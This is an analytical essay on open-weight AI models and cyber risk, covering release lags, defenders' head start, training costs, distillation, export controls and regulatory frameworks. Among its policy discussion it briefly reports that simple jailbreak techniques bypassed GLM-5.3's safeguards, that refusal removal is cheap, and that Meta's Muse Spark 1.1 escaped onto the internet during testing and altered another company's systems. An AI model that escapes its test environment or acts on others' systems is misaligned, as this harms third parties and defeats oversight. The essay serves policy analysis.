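Suppose a new closed model can find flaws in the software that hospitals use, and the hospitals and their suppliers need six months to find those flaws, write fixes and install them. If open-weight models trail by four months, attackers have the capability for two months before the work is done, whereas a seven-month lag lets the hospitals finish a month before attackers have it. AISI's two tests gave lags of four and nearly seven months for the same model, GLM-5.2, so anyone relying on that study to plan could not know which case applied.

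| Months needed to prepare | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 5 |
| 24 | 20 | 17 |

A lag of a few months helps most when defenders need slightly more time than they would otherwise have. It makes little difference to a danger that takes years to prepare for, such as a new pathogen that would require developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine. If there is no adequate defence, a longer lag only postpones the harm.

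The calculation also assumes that defenders start on the first day. If they wait two months, the exposure grows by up to two months. Another assumption is that attackers can't get the same help from the closed model in the meantime, which depends on how well its safeguards hold. The capability may also become cheaper as it spreads. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

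### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Defenders got a head start of this kind in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software entirely by itself. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than putting the model on general sale. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

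AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Open-weight models came close within about five months of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues say GLM-5.3 is also strong at building complete attacks. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, so they have an interest in the comparison, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable for an open-weight model.

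Z.ai itself seems to have thought a short delay was worthwhile. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk and planned to publish them about two weeks after it began offering the model as a service.

The 10,000 vulnerabilities are the best evidence that defenders used the time. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until a programmer writes a fix, the software's maker ships it, and users install it. Attackers can also learn from the fix, because it shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers tested this with Firefox, whose developers publish changes to its code before the update reaches users. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser,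 at roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this was a controlled test and that Firefox has more than 200 million users.

This makes $P$ longer than it first appears. A software company that finds a flaw in May and publishes the fix in September may have done most of the work within the window, but its customers are exposed until they update. By September, an attacker could download a model capable of working out the flaw from the fix. A head start helps most where one organisation finds the flaw, fixes it and controls the affected machines.

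### Whether the head start mattered

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open-weight models, doubts that the danger was ever as great as people claimed. In the autumn he argued that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but as part of a trend that was already under way and would have sped up. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed.

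A wave of critical vulnerabilities followed in late October, in widely used software such as PHP, a programming language for websites, and GitLab, a code-hosting system. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. He is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He points out that an attack needs several things to go right. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only on someone who visits a website the attacker has set up. He also takes reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

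Lambert's evidence has a weakness as a test of whether the delay was useful. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent about five months with Mythos Preview. September could have been quiet because they used those months well, or because there was never much danger. The October wave of disclosures is just as hard to interpret. It shows that many flaws remained after five months, so the head start was too short to find everything, but also that people were finding and fixing them. To separate these explanations, one would need to know how many of the flaws attackers used before a fix was available, and how many of those the Glasswing partners could have caught.

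Others argue that open-weight models help defend systems, so delaying them does harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Project Glasswing covered only the defenders Anthropic chose, and everyone else had to wait for a model they were allowed to use.

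Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This objection can also be used against the case for delay, since four months will not protect hospitals that need two years. Still, the months seem to help some defenders a great deal. A browser maker with its own security team and automatic updates can do a lot in that time, and a hospital benefits indirectly if the makers of its software have early access. A hospital running old equipment that nobody updates gains almost nothing.

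### What restraining closed developers can change

Halting closed developers' work and limiting who gets their models first have nearly opposite effects on defenders, but Premise 4 treats all restraint on these developers as the same.

Suppose closed developers would reach a dangerous capability in January and open-weight developers would reach it in May, but a government makes only the closed developers stop work for a year. If the open-weight developers continue at the same speed, anyone can still download the capability in May, and defenders lose the four months they would have had with it first. In this case the premise is right, and the restriction does harm. The result would be better if open-weight developers depended on closed models to make progress, for example by training on their outputs (distillation), because the halt would then slow them down too.

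If the government instead let the closed developers continue but asked them to give defenders access in January and hold back general sales, the open-weight model would still arrive in May. Defenders would get a four-month head start, and the public would go without a product for part of the year. Anthropic voluntarily did much the same with Mythos Preview. The short lag limits what such an arrangement can achieve but doesn't make it pointless.

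A developer can also lengthen the window by delaying the publication of its weights. Z.ai planned a delay of about two weeks. A two-month delay would eliminate the exposure for the hospitals that need six months and have four.

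## Who trains and releases the next capable open-weight model

About half a dozen companies, most of them Chinese, publish the most capable open-weight models. Premise 5 is that governments cannot stop further releases by acting on a few developers. At the end of 2026, the Chinese and US governments could probably stop most releases by acting together, because every developer near the top is in one of those two countries. Neither government could do it alone, and each year more organisations become able to train a model of any given ability.

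### The developers

| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu | China | GLM-5.3 (autumn 2026) |
| DeepSeek | China | V4-Pro (spring 2026) |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen, a family of many sizes |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo (about the start of December 2026) |
| Google | United States | Gemma 4 (April 2026) |
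| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) |

MiniMax, another Chinese company, also publishes models. Google's Gemma 4 is small, and gpt-oss is more than a year old, so Amazon is the only American company on the list with a recent model near the top. Meta used to be the best-known American publisher of weights, but its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is available only through a hosted service, according to Epoch AI.

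These companies matter even to people who already have a good model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries building on Chinese models depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have. A ministry can keep its copy of Kimi K3 forever, but Moonshot decides whether to release the successor's weights.

Scientists depend on a few families too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles for the models researchers had used. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. Llama's share fell from 12.0% to 8.6% in a year, and Mistral, the main European family, had 0.8%. Chinese institutions account for much of the Qwen use, though. After statistical adjustment, papers with no visible link to China used non-Chinese open-weight models about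 twice as often as Chinese models.

### The cost of a training run

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, which it published in January 2026. The cost of the computing follows from

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per chip-hour}} \times \text{price per chip-hour}.$$

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training keeps it 40% busy, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ in an hour, so K2.5 would have taken about 4 million chip-hours, or 2,000 chips for twelve weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, Hyperstack's July price for spare H100s, that comes to $8 million.

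Kimi K3 cost more to train. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a large model, the run took 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 13 million chip-hours, or 6,000 H100s for three months, at a cost of about $26 million. Renting chips that the owner can't take back mid-run would cost more.

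Besides the final training run, a developer pays for staff, data, experiments and failed runs, which together may cost several times as much as the final run. Even so, many large companies and most governments could afford a few hundred million dollars, though a hobbyist or a university department could not.

Chips may be harder to get than money, at least in China. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. In 2025 the four biggest American technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, and the four biggest Chinese ones less than $40 billion. Several Chinese companies can carry out a training run like K3's, but few can carry out many at once.

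### If the leading open developers had not released

Epoch AI's table of scores allows a rough test of how much depends on one or two companies. We can calculate the lag on a given date with every developer included, then without Moonshot's models, and then without either Moonshot's or Z.ai's.

| Developers included | Lag on 1 March 2026 | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.8 months (Kimi K2.5) | 5.0 months (Kimi K2.6) |
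| All but Moonshot | 10.5 months (GLM-5) | 8.4 months (GLM-5.1) |
| All but Moonshot and Z.ai | 10.5 months (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 12.1 months (DeepSeek-V3.2) |

If Moonshot alone had withheld its weights, the lag would have been more than three months longer on both dates. If Z.ai had also withheld its weights, the lag would have reached a year in April.

GLM-5.1 scored 149.94 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.00, with margins of error several points wide, so a small change in either score could move these figures by months. The table doesn't show whether GLM-5.1's weights were public. If they weren't, the lag without Moonshot in April would also have been about twelve months. The calculation also assumes that the remaining developers would have behaved the same way without Moonshot, but they might have hurried to take its place.

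An American release can quickly shorten the lag. Without Chinese models, the best open-weight model on 3 December would have been Ergo, about six months behind instead of three by Raschka's count. A week earlier, before Amazon released Ergo, that lag would have been considerably longer.

### Why companies give away costly models

Publishing weights suits companies that need customers to notice and trust them. Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after DeepSeek became famous with R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that American customers would not accept a hosted service from a Chinese company, so Z.ai could enter that market only with open models. Li also expected some of the attention to turn into paid use: "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it."

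Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its own hosted service has tripled since the release. Nvidia has an incentive to support open models because people need chips to run them.

A shortage of chips makes publishing a model's weights more attractive. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese companies struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. If other people run the model on their own machines, the developer gets the publicity without supplying the chips.

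The Chinese government gains too. According to Cheung and Wang, China is short of computing power, and Beijing tries to offset this by letting developers worldwide improve Chinese models. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to models that people already use. Eight of them had DeepSeek's spring model running on the day it came out. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run such a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off.

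These reasons can weaken once a company has many paying customers, because giving away its best model then loses it more sales and attracts less new attention. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, and Chinese media reported an argument inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October 2026, and its new investors may eventually question its practice of releasing models for free.

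### What Beijing has signalled

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. Later that month Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the next day President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after the speech.

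Webster reads Xi's speech as evidence that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them, and disagrees with listeners who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights. After mentioning open source, Xi turned to the need to "ensure security and controllability", and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed.

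Webster has no doubt that the government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer systems might change their minds. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to do so, because the state already watches the platforms on which anyone could reach a large Chinese audience. A joint American and British assessment had rated recent Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber ability, which may explain why the cyber threat had not changed officials' minds by August.

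On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and require a licence to export tools that find software vulnerabilities. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) gives the thresholds for large models, as explained by an account linked to state television: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the ten most capable models in the world. Training Kimi K3 probably took about a fifth of that number of operations, but its 2.8 trillion parameters would exceed the size threshold.

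China's draft export controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain, according to the Ministry of Commerce notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). They would also exempt hosted services, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports, so a company could keep selling access to a model even if it needed permission to send the weights abroad.

Permission looks easy to get for now. The ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that companies publishing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences almost as soon as they filed, according to Xie (谢) and Huang (黄) (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Exporters had to start registering at once, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had cleared registration for open releases within a week. The form asks who will receive the technology and in which country, even though anyone can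 download an open release.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month, took the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long support for open weights. The subheading of The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says more cautiously that Beijing "isn't shutting off the outflow now, but is making clear that it can." Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the draft was still open for public comment, fits the second reading. But officials who now approve releases automatically could start refusing them without a new law.

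At a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would need a security assessment, and developers would in principle not publish the most sensitive ones.

American developers are mostly moving towards more open releases. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two months later the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion to become what State of AI describes as a Western answer to DeepSeek. Amazon has since published Ergo. Some American politicians want to restrict Chinese models, but restrictions would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing them.

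### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation gives closed developers a possible way to affect open-weight models made by others. In its original form, a "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to each possible next token. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $q(v)$, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

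$$-\sum_v p(v)\,\log q(v),$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a text begins "The bridge failed because of", and the teacher gives 60% to "corrosion", 30% to "fatigue" and 10% to "overload". An ordinary document would show the student only one of those words. The teacher's probabilities show it all three and how likely each one is.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so they use a cruder method. They send the model many questions, discard the bad answers and fine-tune their own model on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful because the student can also learn how to approach a problem. A developer can also have the stronger model grade the student's attempts and reward the better ones.

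This is cheap compared with training from scratch. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 2 billion tokens, which would cost $30,000 at Moonshot's price for K3's output, or $150,000 at five times that price. But the student has to be a capable model already, because distillation can replace only some of the later stages of training. Someone still has to pay for the earlier run over trillions of words.

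On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using it to build competitors. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

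People disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since the more distillation explains, the less credit Chinese developers get.

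GLM-5.3 is some evidence against the American view, but it is not decisive. It came close to Claude Mythos Preview at attacking software, and Z.ai is unlikely to have collected answers in bulk from Mythos Preview, which only selected defenders could use. However, Z.ai could have learned from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was sold to the public, or reached the same level by its own methods.

New safeguards at Anthropic may provide a better test. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes how the company introduced them in October after reporting large-scale attempts to extract its models' reasoning. Customers can no longer edit conversation history in ways that help extract that reasoning, and Anthropic has separated its older models more strictly from newer ones. If distillation explains most of the catching-up and the safeguards work, Chinese models trained from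 late 2026 onwards should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to test this, because Moonshot probably did much of the work on it before October.

If the US official is right, closed developers have considerable influence over what others can publish. They can check who their customers are, limit how much each account can extract, hide the model's reasoning or sell the newest model only to people they trust. A government could require all of this without any authority over a Chinese company. A developer could still get around these measures by buying access through a reseller or gathering answers that other users have posted online. It could also train its model on the outputs of an earlier open-weight model, since nobody can cut off access to a model that has already been downloaded.

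### The falling cost of catching up

The compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, so each year a rule that binds only today's developers will cover a smaller share of those able to train one. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0 in February 2025 after an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations of training. Ten months later, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored 144.6 with an estimated 4.4 × 10²⁴, less than a seventh as much. The underlying rate of decline is uncertain because both compute figures are estimates and some of the saving may have come from distillation.

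Even if the cost of a given ability fell more slowly, to a third each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $11 million in two years and $1.2 million in four. A government might have to watch a few dozen organisations at $100 million, but a great many university departments could afford to train the model at $1.2 million. A government therefore can't rely on there being few developers if it wants to keep a specific ability out of public hands permanently. It has a better chance of supervising the most advanced models at any given time, because the leading companies keep spending more on each new generation and few others can keep up.

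New entrants are already appearing. Reflection AI's $2 billion is more than seventy times the estimated cost of Kimi K3's final training run. Restrictions can also create an opening for competitors. The day after the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 from foreigners, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could run it regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government released its own open model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana offered one that it promoted as free of export-control risk. Lawfare says the timing was no coincidence. But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order, so the order can explain the advertising better than the model's existence.

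Some of these entrants are less independent than they look. Rio de Janeiro built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing new weights, the city could keep improving the ones it had but would need another supplier for a much stronger base model.

### When one developer holds out

The number of developers matters differently for weights than for CFCs. If plant $i$ puts $e_i$ tonnes of gas into the air, and developer $i$ publishes a best model of ability $a_i$, then

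$$\text{total emissions} = \sum_i e_i, \qquad \text{best open-weight ability} = \max_i a_i.$$

A secret CFC plant adds only its own output to global emissions. The extra emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year, or 2% of the late-1980s global peak, so the treaty kept nearly all of its benefit. But when one developer publishes a model, anyone can get it, and the best capability available is the same even if every other developer holds back.

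If seven CFC producers of equal size each have a 90% chance of obeying a ban, output is expected to fall by 90%. If seven equally capable AI developers each have the same chance and decide independently, the probability that none of them releases model weights is $0.9^7$, or 48%.

A holdout that releases a model is harder to deal with than one that makes CFCs, because there is less time to stop it. The secret CFC-11 producers had to keep their plants running, which gave scientists several years to trace the gas and the authorities a chance to stop production. A developer can publish a model in an afternoon. Punishing the developer might deter the next release, but people would already have the weights.

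The last developer still releasing open-weight models would also gain the most, because everyone who wanted one would have to use its models. Russia's seven CFC producers faced a similar temptation, so the donors withheld 70% of the money until all seven had closed. Open-weight developers have no such agreement. In September 2026, however, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, where their governments could at least discuss an agreement.

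A holdout can publish only what it can train, so a less capable developer does less damage to an agreement by staying out than a more capable one. In April 2026, if Moonshot and Z.ai had withheld their weights and DeepSeek had not, the best open-weight model would have been about a year behind. But later that spring DeepSeek published V4-Pro, which matched a closed model only five months older on the UK AI Security Institute's short security tasks. That release would have undone most of what the other two companies had achieved by withholding their weights.

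## Laws and proposals that act before, at and after release

A CFC quota limited how many tonnes a named company could make. Officials could check compliance against accounts and customs records, and the treaty's definitions set out what the quota didn't cover, such as recycled gas. We can likewise ask whom a rule on AI models binds, how anyone would check compliance and what the rule doesn't cover. The answers are clearest for rules that act before release, while the developer still controls every copy of the weights.

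### Legal duties before release

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of these duties. The developer of a model with "systemic risk", even an open one, must also notify the Commission while developing it and take steps to make it safe and secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

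The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models* notes that the EU's guidance on reducing systemic risk suggests restricting the public release of weights, among other measures. So the Commission could plausibly press a developer to withhold its weights, but it would have to do so before publication.

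A Chinese start-up with no European office can ignore a fine under the EU AI Act more easily than Google can. The Act also does not cover most people who modify models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals uses far less than that, since it takes a few minutes on ordinary hardware.

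California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither exempts open-weight models. Both put their main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. They don't need permission to release a model. The reporting duty is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer that can't see how people use its model may never learn of an incident.

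The thresholds matter a great deal for these models. The table uses Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and the earlier rough calculation for Kimi K3.

| Rule | Threshold | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ operations) | Kimi K3 (about 1.9 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | below | above |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | below | below |
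| China's draft export controls | 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking | below both size limits | above, on parameters |

On 1 March 2026, Kimi K2.5 was the best open-weight model by Epoch AI's scores, and it was under every size limit in the table. As the computation needed for a given ability falls, a fixed threshold will miss more capable models every year.

Massachusetts may go further than California. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes two versions of a bill there. The version Anthropic endorsed would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed the other version, which lacks these provisions.

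### The federal review that leaves open models out

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to let the government examine frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order imposes no licensing or clearance requirement. The White House does not plan to publish the framework that implements the order. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), companies can submit closed models for review, and the text explicitly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted by Axios, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with Washington.

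That explains why the review would not cover Moonshot, but American developers publish weights too. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a model from the tests its predecessor would face just because its developer intends to release its weights.

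A tester can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the common objection that testing such a model is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards later. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. His answer is weak because the developer of a closed model can notice and cancel the account.

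### Frameworks for deciding whether to publish

Several groups, including Özcan and colleagues, have proposed that developers open a model in stages. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start with a closed or restricted release and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient period.

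The most detailed scheme comes partly from a company that publishes frontier weights. In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, issued a framework that sorts models into three zones. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define them roughly as follows:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone fine-tunes the model for harm, and the developer may publish the weights.
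- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as a staged release or access limited to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line, for instance in biology or cyberattack, and the developer suspends the release.

To place a model, the developer considers what the model can do, who might misuse it, where people will run it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The developer should judge ability by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because no filter or account check stands between it and a malicious user. They also want developers to retest after any material change in training data, methods or the tools a model can use.

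Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then customers got access to the hosted service, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages gave Z.ai time to find a reason to stop, but once the weights were public, vetting no longer limited who could use the model.

The framework is voluntary. It sets no numerical limit that an outsider could check, as an inspector could check tonnes of CFC-12, and two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave out the danger that a model escapes human control, since they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. That is debatable, because a developer can switch off a closed model that misbehaves but can't switch off copies of an open-weight model running on machines it doesn't know about.

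### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Many of these decisions depend on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds compared with what people can already get elsewhere. The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models now available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that some developers compare a new model with human performance, others with their own previous model or a competitor's.

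Let $R_0$ be the yearly chance of some kind of attack without modern AI, and $R_n$ the chance after the $n$-th release. A developer that compares its model with the last one published looks only at $R_n - R_{n-1}$. But the increases add up:

$$R_n - R_0 = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (R_k - R_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the chance starts at 1%, each release adds 0.4 percentage points, and developers consider any increase under 0.5 points acceptable. The first ten releases all pass, and together they raise the chance to 5%. A regulator who fixed the baseline at $R_0$ and allowed a total increase of two points would have stopped the sixth release.

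Transport regulators in Europe apply a stricter version of the test, which requires a new system to be no riskier overall than the existing state of the art, so that small increases in risk can't accumulate. Unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new model adds to all the earlier ones in circulation.

One company's decision can also loosen another's standards. Under its policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft weighs what a model adds to available tools, "including currently available open-weights models". If a less careful developer publishes something dangerous, Microsoft's next model looks safer by comparison. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could erode suddenly, if one defector prompts many companies to drop their safeguards, or too gradually for anyone to notice. *Toward Risk Thresholds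 for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also warns that people may come to treat intolerable risks as normal.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes institutions for using the idea of marginal risk to justify taking unacceptable risks. Several developers can all use this excuse at once. Suppose three developers are each 80% likely, independently of the others, to publish a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 99.2%. With only two of them, it would still be 96%, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points.

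Tse and colleagues acknowledge the cumulative problem and ask developers to review it periodically. But they scale their precautions to how a model compares with the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one that equals it gets standardised tests and shared safety guidance. The second set of precautions seems too lenient for an open-weight model. A malicious user of a closed model still has to get past its safeguards, so an open model with the same scores may add a lot of risk.

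AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues against permanently confining open models to abilities that closed ones have already tried out. It grants that a frontier model's risks may be unfamiliar, and that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if they emerge after release. A fixed baseline with a limit on the total increase would let a developer publish at the frontier if the evidence supported it. The hard part is estimating $R_n$, because nobody can measure the chance of a rare attack the way a plant manager can weigh gas.

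### Export controls at the moment of publication

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded any model whose weights were public, so a company would have needed permission to send a model's weights to a customer in China, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including people in China.

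The exclusion was consistent with American export law, which generally does not cover information that anyone can freely obtain, since licensing one recipient achieves little when everybody else already has it. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exclusion left most open development outside the controls. Companies never had to comply with the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the new administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

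Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints". Once weights are public, there is no exporter left to license. Before release, the government can require the developer to apply for permission, as it did with Anthropic's closed models in June 2026. It is unclear whether that order was lawful because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, courts have not settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a question and gets an answer. Sending the weights themselves abroad looks more like an ordinary export, since the recipient gets a file it can keep, run and alter.

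Others think the June episode shows that such controls fail. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the government could not sustain the order while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. This may partly explain why the government lifted the order, but Anthropic had also added safeguards by then. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and suggests paying more attention to the firms that give people access to models.

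### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway.

Courts dealt with a similar question when the government restricted the export of encryption software in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code was protected expression because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the export licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking). The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing produced no ruling.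 Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did.

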